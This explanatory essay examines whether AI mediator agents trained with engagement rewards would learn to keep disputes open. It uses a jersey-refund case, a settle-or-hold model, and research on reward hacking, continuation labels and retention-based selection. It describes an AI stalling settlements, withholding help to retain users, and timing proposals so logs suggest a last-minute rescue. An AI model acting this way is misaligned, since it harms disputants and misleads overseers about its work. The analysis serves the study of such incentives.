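# Would AI mediators rewarded for engagement learn to keep disputes open?

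## What does a mediator agent do, and what might it be rewarded for?

A mediator agent is an AI system that talks with the parties to a dispute and helps them reach their own agreement, without power to impose one. Recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A developer can train such a system by reinforcement learning. The system tries out responses, a program scores the results by a measure the developer chooses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some measures give higher scores for more conversation. Since the parties usually stop talking once their dispute is settled, a mediator agent trained on such a measure might learn to keep disputes open.

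### A quarrel over a jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller in a dispute with a language model playing the buyer. Some had an AI mediator, some a human one, and some none. In the dispute, the buyer orders a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew, thinks the wrong one arrived, and asks for a refund. The seller refuses, saying the buyer misread the listing, and each then posts a hostile review of the other.

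*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, describes role-play instructions in which the two sides disagree about a fact. The buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey and got a generic one, while the seller believes the listing never mentioned Kobe Bryant. Each side also feels wronged, which Hale and colleagues say distinguishes a dispute from an ordinary negotiation. Disputants focus on a past injustice, while negotiators focus on a possible deal. Anger that might win a concession in a negotiation tends to provoke retaliation in a dispute.

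The mediator agent first lets each side state its claims, then names the issues. The dispute Hale and Gratch studied has four: whether the seller refunds all, part or none of the price; whether the buyer retracts the bad review of the seller; whether the seller retracts the one of the buyer; and who apologizes. The mediator also needs to know what matters most to each side, so Hale and Gratch had each side spread 100 points over the issues and showed it the result. The buyer, whose preferences the researchers fixed in advance, put 57 points on getting a refund. The human sellers put an average of 38.9 points on avoiding a refund and 30.3 on getting the buyer's review removed.

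Under the experiment's scoring rule, both sides can gain from a deal. If the seller refunds in full and the buyer takes down their review, but the seller's review stays up and nobody apologizes, the buyer gets 57 points and the average seller gets 46. If either walks away, both get zero.

Next the mediator puts proposals to the parties. One AI mediator in the experiment suggested that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it and accept a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. The parties can accept, amend, refuse or leave. If they accept, the mediator records the terms and the case closes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same process, in five stages adapted from a Harvard handbook: a briefing, opening statements, fact-checking with a first proposal,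 bargaining, and closure.

### How reinforcement learning would enter

Hale and Gratch used two ready-made OpenAI models for their mediator and gave them written instructions instead of training them on disputes. The models were to let the parties settle matters themselves where possible and to step in when, for instance, the talk turned hostile or got stuck. A developer who wanted to go further could train the mediator on thousands of refund disputes.

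After each message from the buyer or the seller, the agent can, for example, stay silent, ask a question, propose terms, or suggest a break. Each of these is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Early in training, the agent might respond to a furious seller by asking a question half the time and proposing terms a tenth of the time. Further training changes those probabilities. An *episode* is one complete run through the task, here a single dispute from the first complaint to an agreement or a walk-out.

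A *reward* is a number that the training program assigns to what just happened. The *return* is the total reward that an agent collects over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ is the reward in the second, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every round after the first, so with γ at 0.95, a point in the tenth round is worth about 0.63 of a point in the first. The training program runs many episodes with real or simulated people. It makes the actions that tended to precede high returns more likely, so it encourages good mediation only to the extent that the reward measures it.

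A program can compute some rewards by counting. Others, such as a reward for fairness, require judgement, and no developer can ask a person to rate the mediator after each of a million practice messages. Developers usually collect a limited number of human ratings and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts a score, such as a user's approval. Its predictions then serve as the reward. A developer could just as well train a reward model to predict whether the user will write back.

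### Four ways to pay for the same settlement

An *engagement reward* is a training reward that rises with use of the service, and it can take three forms. An interaction-count reward gives the mediator a fixed amount for every exchange. A *retention reward* gives it an amount when a party comes back after a set time. A continued-usage reward accrues for as long as people keep using the service, whether the developer measures that in minutes, active days or months of subscription. The mediator receives a *resolution bonus*, by contrast, only once, when it records the dispute as settled.

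An exchange here is one message from each party plus whatever the mediator adds. The quickest settlement on Hale and Gratch's platform took about four exchanges, because neither side could propose a final deal until the two had sent eight messages in total. Two versions of the refund case could end on identical terms, with the parties settling in 4 exchanges on the first evening in one and in 20 exchanges, at two a day for ten days, in the other. The point values below are invented for illustration, and the figures in brackets are returns with a discount factor of 0.95 per exchange.

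| Reward | Rule | 4 exchanges, one evening | 20 exchanges, ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction count | 1 point per exchange | 4 (3.71) | 20 (12.83) |
| Retention | 1 point for each party who writes again seven days after the opening | 0 (0) | 2 (0.98) |
| Continued usage | 1 point for each day on which either party uses the service | 1 (1.00) | 10 (6.58) |
| Resolution bonus | 10 points at settlement | 10 (8.57) | 10 (3.77) |

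All three engagement rewards are higher for the slow version, even though the buyer and the seller quarrel for nine more days to reach the same agreement. The resolution bonus is the same for both versions unless the developer adds discounting, which makes it more than twice as large for the fast version.

The score in the retention row depends more on when people talk than on how much they talk. Twenty exchanges in a single evening would earn nothing under that rule. Retention can also reward good work, since a buyer who liked the quick settlement and brought a new dispute a week later would earn the fast mediator a point. The table also assumes both endings, but a real agent would have to keep two irritated people talking for ten days when they can leave at any time.

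Hale and Gratch paid the human mediators in the jersey experiment something close to a resolution bonus. The mediators received a flat $3.50, plus between $1.50 and $3.00 if the parties agreed, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the deal captured. They received no bonus if a party walked out, and nothing extra for prolonging the talks.

### Why anyone would choose an engagement reward

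Verifying a good settlement takes time. After the buyer and seller click "accept", the jersey still has to go back, the refund has to clear, and two reviews have to change. The developer could know only after some weeks that this was a *durable settlement*, an agreement that the parties still keep at a later check, and would have to contact people who have little reason to answer. Acceptance on the day is a weak substitute. Chen and colleagues count a simulated mediation as a success only if every party accepts the final solution, but they measure satisfaction separately because people can accept a deal and remain unhappy with it.

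A message count, by contrast, is already in the server log and is available for training after every exchange. With only a single verdict at the end of a dispute, it is harder to determine which of the mediator's twenty messages helped, so training requires many more disputes. If the service relies on subscriptions, advertising or usage fees, engagement also tracks income, and a product team probably watches those figures every week already. A developer could choose an engagement reward for these reasons without wanting to prolong anyone's quarrel.

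### What customer-service vendors charge for

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service have chosen different definitions of a unit of useful work. These agents are not mediators, since they act for the business that pays for them, but they typically handle refund complaints.

In late August 2026, Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* listed customer-facing agents at $2 per conversation. Salesforce had charged that amount from the start, regardless of the task's difficulty, and later added a price per action (a step such as looking up an order). Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets a standard action at 20 credits, or $0.10. In July 2026, the company added a third option, a ready-made Help Agent at $2 per resolution, with no charge if the customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback. Other vendors sell by resolution at about half that price. In early September, Fin's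 *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* listed a price of $0.99 per outcome, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month. Atlassian's *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* lists $1.00 per resolution, with a language model judging whether the agent resolved the request. Salesforce (2026) announced on September 10 that it had completed its purchase of Fin.

Under Salesforce's per-conversation price, the refund complaint costs $2 whether it takes 4 exchanges or 20, provided they all fall within one conversation. The per-resolution price is also $2 in both cases if the agent succeeds. Only per-action pricing makes the longer conversation cost more, $2.00 rather than $0.40 if each exchange takes one action. A vendor that charges by the conversation therefore gains nothing from a longer one, and pays for the extra computing.

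Under per-conversation pricing, the gain comes from another conversation. *What is per-conversation pricing?*, a blog post by the competing vendor My AskAI, describes an Agentforce conversation, as Salesforce first sold it, as a session within a 24-hour window. On that definition, the ten-day version of the refund case would come to roughly ten conversations and $20. Fin's rule has the opposite effect because Fin cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, as Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

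Vendors that charge per resolution count silence as success. According to Sher, a customer who leaves frustrated after Fin's answer, without asking for anything further, is a billable resolution. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin raised the same point with a Salesforce product head, who said that a messaging session of more than two turns counts as resolved if two hours pass with no feedback and no request for a human. Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, makes this the main argument against per-resolution pricing. Jiang is product director at Decagon, which offers both per-resolution and per-conversation pricing, and argues that charging by the conversation removes any incentive to "push partial resolutions". Jiang also reports, without giving figures, that most of Decagon's customers prefer per-conversation pricing, but vendors have their own reasons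 to prefer invoices that nobody can dispute.

The reward used in training determines which behaviours become more likely, and it can differ from what a company charges for. A company could charge by the conversation and train entirely on customer ratings, so these prices don't establish what Salesforce or Fin trains on. But pricing can still influence training. Billing already labels every conversation as billable or not, so that label is tempting to train on. A team choosing between two versions of an agent will also find it hard to drop the one that brings in more money, even if the training reward didn't include revenue.

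### Stalling and slowness

*Stalling* is behaviour that keeps a dispute open longer than its settlement requires, whether or not anything in the system represents that as a goal. An observer can therefore identify stalling without deciding what the agent "wants", but must estimate how long the settlement required. This is hard to estimate because good mediators are often slow.

Some disputes need time to cool. Hale and Gratch print part of a conversation about a jersey, led by a human mediator, in which both sides had come to accept a return for a full refund. The buyer then refused to apologize unless the seller admitted a mistake, the seller broke off talks, and the buyer walked away. A mediator who paused the talks until the next morning would have added a day but might have saved the deal. Letting people vent also takes time, and Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in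 which most professional mediators encouraged the free expression of emotion.

Checking facts also takes time. The buyer and seller can argue about Kobe Bryant indefinitely if nobody looks at the original listing. Asking for the listing takes an exchange or two and may end the argument.

A mediator should sometimes reopen a matter that looked closed. Suppose the parties agree on the refund in 4 exchanges and the agent records the case as settled while both hostile reviews are still up. This is a *premature settlement*, an agreement recorded before anyone has dealt with all the parties' claims. A competent mediator would go back to the reviews, even though doing so makes the case longer and raises every engagement figure.

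A long mediation does not by itself show that the mediator is stalling. In the jersey experiment, the AI mediators stepped in more often than the human ones (7.1 times per dispute against 6.2), and fewer of their disputes ended in a walk-out (47.3% against 58.0%). The difference in walk-outs could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Still, an auditor who went by message counts would have flagged the AI mediators, whose record was, if anything, better.

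A missing step would be better evidence of stalling. Suppose that by the fourth exchange the agent has seen the listing, both parties have calmed down, and the agent knows that the buyer cares most about the refund and the seller cares a good deal about the review. If it spends the next sixteen exchanges asking about the stitching on the jersey and never proposes the obvious trade, it is stalling. A researcher could check this by restarting simulated parties from the fourth exchange with a mediator that does propose the trade, and seeing whether they accept it.

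## When does a reward for engagement make stalling the best policy?

By the fourth exchange of the refund case, the mediator agent could propose the obvious trade or ask another question about the stitching. A few quantities determine which choice earns more under an engagement reward, and a small model, invented here for illustration, specifies exactly how.

### Settle or hold

Each round is one exchange, in which the mediator either settles the dispute or holds it open. The mediator receives a reward of c in every round, including the one in which the parties settle, and a one-off resolution bonus, B, when they settle. If the mediator holds the dispute open, the parties give up and leave after that round with probability q, the drop-out rate. As before, γ is the discount factor.

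The next round's reward is therefore worth less than this round's, because it is discounted and because the parties may have left by then. Multiplying the discount factor γ by the probability 1 − q that the parties stay gives β = γ(1 − q), the present value of one point that the mediator will collect next round if the parties are still there.

If the mediator settles now, it collects c + B and the episode ends. If it holds for one round and then settles, it can expect c + β(c + B). This round's c appears in both totals and drops out of the comparison, so holding is better when β(c + B) is greater than B. Rearranged, that is:

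B < βc/(1 − β)

The right-hand side equals βc + β²c + β³c + …, the present value of all the later engagement rewards the mediator would collect if it never settled. Settling ends those rewards, so the bonus has to exceed their present value.

If c = 1, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.05, then β = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and the threshold is 0.9405/0.0595, or about 15.8. Holding is the better choice if the bonus is less than 15.8 times the reward for one round. If a developer added the 10-point resolution bonus from the earlier table to the interaction-count reward, expecting the bonus to dominate, the mediator's best policy would still be to hold.

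In this model, the best policy is either to settle at once or never to settle. If keeping the dispute open is the better choice in one round, it is also the better choice in the next, because nothing about the situation has changed. The best policy is never to settle when the bonus is 15, and to settle at once when it is 17. The model leaves out that real disputes change from round to round and that some agreements get better with more work.

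It also assumes that the parties accept whatever the mediator proposes. The threshold is still 15.8 if they accept only half the time and otherwise carry on as before. Each proposal is then half as likely to replace the mediator's future engagement rewards with the bonus, which halves the gain or loss from proposing but doesn't change whether proposing is worthwhile.

A retention reward works differently because the mediator receives it on a particular date. Suppose the mediator gets nothing per round, 2 points if both parties write again seven days after the opening, and 5 points at settlement. With one round a day and the same β, settling today is worth 5 points, while waiting n days for the retention reward and then settling is worth βⁿ × 7. If a dispute is ready to settle on the opening day, settling immediately is better, because waiting the full week is worth only 4.6. With five days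 or fewer to go, waiting is worth more than 5. The best policy therefore settles the easiest disputes immediately and holds the others until the seventh day before settling them.

### The starting policy makes no difference

So far the comparison has been between fixed plans, but training starts from a policy that mixes its actions and adjusts from there. Suppose the mediator settles with probability p in each round and otherwise holds. Write V for the return it can expect from a round in which the dispute is still open. Then V = c + pB + (1 − p)βV, which gives:

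V = (c + pB)/(1 − (1 − p)β)

With B = 5 and p = 0.3, V is about 7.3. Holding in this round and then following the same policy is worth 1 + 0.9405 × 7.3, or about 7.9, while settling is worth 6. Training will therefore make this mediator hold more often.

The same is true for any other value of p. Holding beats settling when βV is greater than B. Substituting the formula for V and multiplying out cancels every term containing p, which leaves B < βc/(1 − β) again. The size of the advantage does change with p, as the figures for B = 5 show.

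| Chance of settling in each round | Return from settling now | Return from holding now | Average length | Share of disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6.7 | 1.1 rounds | 99% |
| 30% | 6 | 7.9 | 3.0 rounds | 90% |
| 10% | 6 | 10.2 | 6.9 rounds | 69% |
| 0% | 6 | 16.8 | 20 rounds | 0% |

A mediator that nearly always settles gains only 0.7 of a point by holding, a difference that random variation in real conversations could easily hide. The advantage grows as the mediator holds more often, because the round after a held round is more likely to be another rewarded one. From a start of 30%, training pushes the average case from about 3 rounds towards 20, and the share of cases settled from 90% towards zero. Cases then end only because 5% of the remaining parties walk out after each round.

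The one exception is a policy that always settles. It never holds a dispute open, so training can't compare the reward for holding with the reward for settling. Language models rarely start out that rigid, since the same prompt can produce many different replies.

### Discounting and caps

If the developer doesn't discount and the parties never leave, β equals 1 and the threshold's denominator is zero, so no finite bonus is large enough.

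Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reached the same conclusion about software agents that learn from a person's approval and disapproval. People tend to approve more than they disapprove. In two earlier experiments they re-examined, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative. As a result, there is often a loop of behaviour that earns a net positive reward each time the agent repeats it. Without discounting (γ = 1), the best policy is then to repeat the loop forever and never reach the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

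Knox and Stone tested it on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already used feedback to try to teach agents to reach the top, and Knox and Stone used a model of each person's feedback as the reward for a new agent. With γ at 1, all 19 reward models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

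Discounting future rewards more heavily weakens the effect. In the settle-or-hold model, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the threshold from 15.8 to 5.9, and with γ at 0 any positive bonus is enough. The car also performed best with low discount factors. But an agent that ignores the future will also ignore actions that only help later. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone trained agents to cross a small maze and then blocked the usual route. Of the 19 agents that had learned the maze well with γ at 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, but none trained with γ below 0.9 did. A very short-sighted mediator might never ask to see the original listing, because the question helps only an exchange or two later. Ignoring the future also doesn't always prevent stalling. A continuation label, which marks a message as good if the user replied to it, can reward stalling even if the agent considers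 only the immediate reward.

A developer could instead cap the number of rounds. In the last permitted round there is no later reward to lose, so the mediator should settle and take the bonus. The comparison in every earlier round is unchanged, so if the bonus is below the threshold, the best policy is to hold until the last permitted round and then settle. With B = 5 and a cap of 20 rounds, this policy is worth about 13.4 points, compared with 6 for settling at once, but only 38% of the parties would still be there to accept the deal.

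A tighter cap limits the damage from stalling more than it weakens the incentive to stall. With a cap of four rounds, waiting until the end is worth 7.8 points, which is still more than 6, but the parties lose only three rounds. The cap would also have to allow enough rounds for hard disputes, which leaves room for stalling in easy ones.

The mediator can time its settlement this way only if it can tell which round is the last. If it can't, it has to treat round 20 like round 2, and with these numbers its best policy is never to settle. Knox and Stone stopped each of the car's attempts after 400 steps, and the agents that had learned to circle kept circling until then.

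### Why a reward per round is often harmless

Many reinforcement learning systems give a constant reward at every step without causing problems. Suppose every mediation lasted exactly ten exchanges, whatever the mediator did. One point per exchange would add ten points to the return of every policy, so the best policy would not change. Knox and Stone point out that adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends.

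A constant reward per exchange becomes a problem when the mediator's own actions determine the number of exchanges. Each additional exchange then adds a point to the return, so the reward encourages longer mediation, even if the developer added it for some other purpose.

Rewarding length is sometimes the right choice. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on training robots to move, describes a constant "survival" reward at each time step, intended to encourage longer episodes. This suits a walking robot, whose attempts usually end early because it has fallen over. But a mediation can end early because the parties have agreed, so the same reward could discourage a mediator from helping them settle.

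*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a task very close to settle-or-hold. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The task has two versions that differ only in their rewards. The best policy is to stay when every reward is +1 and to leave at once when every reward is −1.

The second version suggests an obvious fix, subtracting a point from the mediator's reward for each exchange, but a walk-out would stop the penalties just as a settlement would. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both stalling and premature endings in agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. When all the rewards were positive, the agents failed to learn the task and their episodes always ran to the time limit. When all the rewards were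 negative, the agents did better on tasks that could end only in success. On tasks that could also end in other ways, they finished sooner than agents with a more neutral reward but succeeded less often.

The same problem arises in language models when training scores each step of an answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward model that judged every step. When they added up the scores, the total depended on the number of steps as well as their quality. Preliminary "thinking" steps scored well and attempted solutions often didn't, so a model learned to produce the thinking without the solution. Cheng and colleagues instead valued each answer by its lowest-scoring step, so adding steps could not raise its value.

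Averaging the scores is less reliable. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that, under one averaging rule, put the whole solution into a single step to get a perfect score. When the reward gave weight to the share of correct steps, they broke simple operations into many tiny ones. A mediator scored on its average exchange might likewise rush the parties to agreement or pad the dispute with easy, pleasant exchanges, depending on how the developer computed the average. Researchers have also tried to train agents to show no tendency to extend or shorten an episode, using rewards such as the one *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes.

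### Won't the parties just leave?

Two irritated people are unlikely to sit through sixteen exchanges about stitching. This objection is serious, and the model partly supports it. Impatient parties may leave, which makes the mediator's future reward less certain, so a smaller bonus is enough to make settling worthwhile. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are as follows.

| Drop-out rate per round | Bonus needed to make settling better |
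|---|---|
| 0% | 99 |
| 1% | 49.3 |
| 5% | 15.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

With a bonus of 5, settling becomes the better choice once the drop-out rate passes about 16% per round. At that rate, half the parties would be gone after four rounds of stalling. Nobody has measured how quickly people abandon a stalling mediator. Over ten rounds, a steady drop-out rate of around 6% per round would produce about the share of walk-outs seen with AI mediators in the jersey experiment. But Hale and Gratch's mediators weren't trying to prolong the disputes, and nobody in the experiment was really waiting for a refund.

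Many parties to real disputes stay in mediation because they have no better alternative. A marketplace might freeze the buyer's money until the case closes. A contract might require mediation before either side can sue. Separated parents might rely on the mediator for every message they send each other. If the drop-out rate for such people is 1%, the bonus has to exceed the reward for 49 rounds, so the incentive to stall is strongest with the parties who have the fewest alternatives. A developer who tested the service on volunteers with nothing at stake would probably see much higher drop-out, and might wrongly conclude that the bonus was large enough.

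The model also treats the drop-out rate as fixed, although the mediator's messages affect it. A mediator that never settles collects an average of 16.8 points with a drop-out rate of 5%, and 50.3 points with a rate of 1%. Training would therefore reward anything that stops people from leaving, which might include patient listening or repeated hints that the other side is about to give in.

Trying to keep users can be good for them. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, designed a matching algorithm that directly optimizes user retention. Algorithms that maximize the total number of matches tend to give some users far too many and others very few, and the neglected users eventually quit. On data from a large dating platform, the new algorithm kept more users than algorithms designed for matches or fairness. Users had been leaving because the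 service failed them, so the new algorithm kept them by serving them better. A mediator can also keep people this way, but it can instead delay some of its help. It could get one hostile review taken down today, which gives the buyer a reason to stay, and leave the refund for next week.

A mediator that can tell when people are losing patience can also time its proposal. Suppose the parties start with a drop-out rate of 5%, then permanently lose patience, and the rate rises to 30%. With a bonus of 5, the best policy is to hold until the rate rises and then propose the trade that was available all along. In the logs, the mediator would appear to have rescued a difficult case at the last minute.

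### Reputation and repeat custom

A mediator that settles disputes quickly should also attract more of them. Let F be the discounted reward from later cases that the mediator would get by settling but not by stalling. Settling is then better when B + F exceeds the threshold. With B = 5 and a threshold of 15.8, F has to be more than 10.8. A later case that the mediator settles immediately is worth 6 points, so each settlement would eventually have to bring in about 1.8 extra cases, and more if they arrive much later.

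That seems far too many for the buyer of a single jersey, but it is quite possible for an online shop with hundreds of refund complaints a month. Repeat use could therefore restore the incentive to settle disputes that involve a business. The mediator would have more reason to please the business than the buyer, though, and if it learned from the business's return visits, it might settle quickly on terms that favour the seller.

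Repeat business also favors settling if disputes are waiting in a queue and each starts as soon as the previous one ends. The mediator then receives c in the next round whether it settles the current dispute or holds it open, so c cancels out, and any positive bonus makes settling better.

Knox and Stone tried a version of this in their maze. When reaching the goal ended the task, agents succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. They explain that an agent that reached the goal was "effectively penalized" because it could no longer collect the positive reward available in the maze. They then changed the task so that an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start, and later rewards still counted towards its return. With this change, performance was similar at every discount factor below 1.

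Even a moderate wait between cases brings much of the problem back. If the mediator has to wait ten rounds for its next case, the bonus must exceed about 6.1 rounds' pay, and with a wait of fifty rounds it must exceed about 12.6. More importantly, a mediator agent can handle thousands of disputes at once, so unlike a human mediator, it doesn't lose time for a new case by keeping an old one open. It earns the same from the new case whether it settles the old one or holds it, so the threshold goes back to 15.8.

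For reputation to discourage stalling, it also has to affect the mediator's training. If each episode is a single dispute, the return includes nothing that happens after the dispute ends, such as a customer warning their friends a month later. The company would lose business and could change the reward, but it would first have to realize that stalling was the cause. The parties may not be much help with that, because each pair sees only its own case.

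A retention reward counts later visits, whether people return to continue an open dispute or to start a new one. If 5% of parties with an open dispute drop out each day, about 70% will still be there a week later. Far fewer people whose dispute is settled will have started a new one by then. Unless the reward distinguishes between the two kinds of visit, keeping a dispute open is the more dependable way to earn it.

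*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2025) offers a more optimistic argument from economics. It models a profit-maximizing platform, such as a job site or a dating app, that decides which kinds of people each user meets. Some users are more productive or desirable than others. Wittbrodt proves that a platform that charges only while users are searching gains nothing by prolonging the search with bad introductions, provided the less desirable users are willing to match with one another. Worse introductions reduce the value of the service, and therefore what the platform can charge for it. They also make the platform's cheaper plan more attractive to users who would otherwise buy the better one.

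The result depends on what the platform controls. In another version of the model, users pay continuously and the platform also decides how often they meet people. It may then profit from slowing down meetings for the less desirable users, because this makes the cheap plan worse and gives the others a reason to keep paying more.

The users Wittbrodt describes know what they are buying and won't pay more than it is worth to them, so a platform that wastes their time has to lower its price. Unlike a price, a mediator agent's engagement reward, c, stays at 1 point per exchange even when the exchange is worth nothing to the parties. The developer sets c before training starts, and the parties never see it.

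## How could training teach stalling if nobody intends it?

Training changes the probability of particular messages a little at a time, while the developer mostly looks at average scores. The mediator agent never calculates the settle-or-hold threshold, but stalling could still arise in three ways: through credit that training passes back to earlier messages, through labels on single messages, and through the choice of which version to release.

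### Credit for whatever came before

In the simplest training method, known as REINFORCE, the program runs a batch of disputes and then goes back over every message the mediator sent. For each message, it takes the return from that point on and subtracts a baseline, usually the average return. It then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, in proportion to the result:

Δθ ∝ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

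Here Gₜ is the return from message t onwards, b is the baseline, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of message aₜ in situation sₜ under the policy. The last part of the formula, ∇ log π, is the direction to move the parameters to make that message more likely. Training therefore makes messages with above-average returns more likely and those with below-average returns less likely.

Suppose the batch contains the fast and slow versions of the refund case, with one point per exchange and a discount factor of 0.95. They are identical until the fourth exchange, when the mediator proposes the obvious trade in the fast version and asks about the stitching in the slow one. The proposal has a return of 1, because the dispute ends there. The question has a return of 11.6, because sixteen more exchanges follow it. The average is 6.3, so training makes the question more likely and the proposal less likely.

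The calculation doesn't account for why the slow case went on. Perhaps the buyer was furious and would have argued for another sixteen exchanges whatever the mediator asked. Over thousands of disputes, such accidents tend to average out, since furious buyers turn up after proposals as well as after questions. But more exchanges tend to follow questions than proposals, and more data makes that pattern clearer.

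Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, measured how this kind of credit affects conversation length. They trained a simulated user on chats between players of an online game and its characters. The reward for each chatbot message was one minus the probability that the simulated user would end the chat after it. In the full method, 30% of the credit for a message came from its own reward and 70% came from the rewards at the end of several sampled continuations.

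Adding the credit from later turns to the rest of the method lengthened the average chat from 4.53 to 5.23 exchanges, out of a maximum of 10. Five hired evaluators then held 20 conversations with the fully trained model and 20 with the model before reinforcement learning. Their chats averaged 4.95 exchanges with the trained model and 4.53 with the earlier one, but the evaluators rated the two almost equally engaging, at 2.77 and 2.79 out of 4. GPT-5, acting as a judge, gave the trained model the higher score.

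There is nothing to settle in a chat with a game character, so the additional exchanges weren't stalling. But they suggest that training can prolong conversations without making them more engaging to the people in them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this danger and list "forced conversation retention" and repetitive questions as forms of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward as written but doesn't do what its designers wanted.

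### A label that marks every ending as bad

A developer can avoid tracing credit back through a long conversation by scoring each message separately. A *continuation label* marks a message as good if the user replied to it and bad if the conversation stopped there. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used such labels to train reward models for the chatbot app Chai. If a mediator sends six messages, the rule gives these labels.

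| Message | What the mediator does | What the parties do | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks each side what happened | Both explain | Good |
| 2 | Asks the seller for the original listing | The seller posts it | Good |
| 3 | Asks which issue matters most to each side | Both answer | Good |
| 4 | Asks both to stop trading insults | The buyer grumbles, the seller agrees | Good |
| 5 | Proposes a full refund if the buyer removes the bad review | Both accept | Good |
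| 6 | Records the terms and closes the case | Neither writes again | Bad |

This is a good mediation, and the only message marked bad is the one that finished it. The same happens in every other successful case, so a reward model trained on these labels learns that closing messages score badly. The model might predict a 2% chance of a reply to the sixth message, since a few people write back to say thank you. Suppose that, instead of sending that message, the mediator asks whether anyone wants to note the condition of the jersey before it records the terms. Most people would answer, so the model might predict a 90% chance of a reply.

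If the prediction is the reward, the question earns 0.90 and closing the case earns 0.02. The mediator would prefer the question even if it looked no further than its next message, so a discount factor of zero gives no protection. In the settle-or-hold model, any resolution bonus made such a short-sighted mediator settle. Here the bonus would have to be more than 0.88, because the continuation label gives the closing message a low score. After the parties answer the question about the jersey's condition, the mediator faces the same comparison again.

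The label also can't distinguish a settlement from a walk-out. If the mediator insults the buyer and the buyer leaves, again only the last message is labeled bad. If the buyer stays to argue, the insult is labeled good. In a casual chat, a reply is weak evidence that the user was enjoying the conversation, but in a quarrel it may only show that someone is still angry.

Irvine and colleagues also tried stricter versions of the rule, which mark the last two, four or eight messages as bad. Their reasoning is that a dull stretch, not just one dull message, drives people away. In the refund case, marking the last two messages would label the proposal as bad too. Marking the last four would leave only the opening question and the request for the listing as good, and would penalize the mediator for everything it did to bring the parties together.

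Users can also end a conversation because their problem is solved. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant on simulated users whose instructions allow them to end the chat once they have a satisfactory solution. If a developer labeled the assistant's messages in those conversations by whether the user continued, the messages that solved the problem would be among those marked bad.

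### Choosing the version that keeps people

Suppose a developer uses neither of these rewards and trains the mediator only on the parties' ratings. The team still has to choose which version to release, probably by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. If the team releases whichever version brings more people back a week later, it selects for retention even though retention was never part of the training reward.

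Companies do select chatbots for engagement. Irvine and colleagues first tested their reward models on conversation length, then ran a thirty-day retention test on those that beat the previous best. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger whose engagement rose over nine months as its developers improved it version by version. The reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement among real users fell. The developers concluded that they had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores and decided to keep that figure below 65% in later versions. They trusted live engagement over the reward model when the two disagreed.

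Selecting mediators for retention could lengthen cases over successive releases. Suppose a team trains five candidates for each release, all starting from the previous winner, and releases the one with the best retention. Chance differences in training give the candidates' average case lengths a standard deviation of half an exchange, and the candidate with the longest cases has the best retention. On average, the longest of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.6 exchanges. After ten releases, a mediator that began with an average of 4 exchanges would be close to 10. Real retention figures would track case length much less closely, so the drift would be slower, but it could continue without anyone on the team noticing.

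*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect in small experiments. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would raise a learner's score but the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training procedure can *reveal* the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues had an agent repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earned a full point more in the next. They set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect. With ordinary training, it almost always defected.

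They then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common, especially in large populations. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but agents that happened to cooperate accumulated benefits and so survived selection.

Asking a pointless question could be the mediator's version of cooperating, because it might slightly lower today's rating but bring the parties back next week. A training reward based on today's rating doesn't include whether they return, but a retention test measures it.

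A shorter test might not solve the problem. Agents still learned to cooperate when selection was based on only one round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is already benefiting from it. Similarly, a mediator that stalls this week was probably stalling last week, so it begins the test with disputes it has already kept open.

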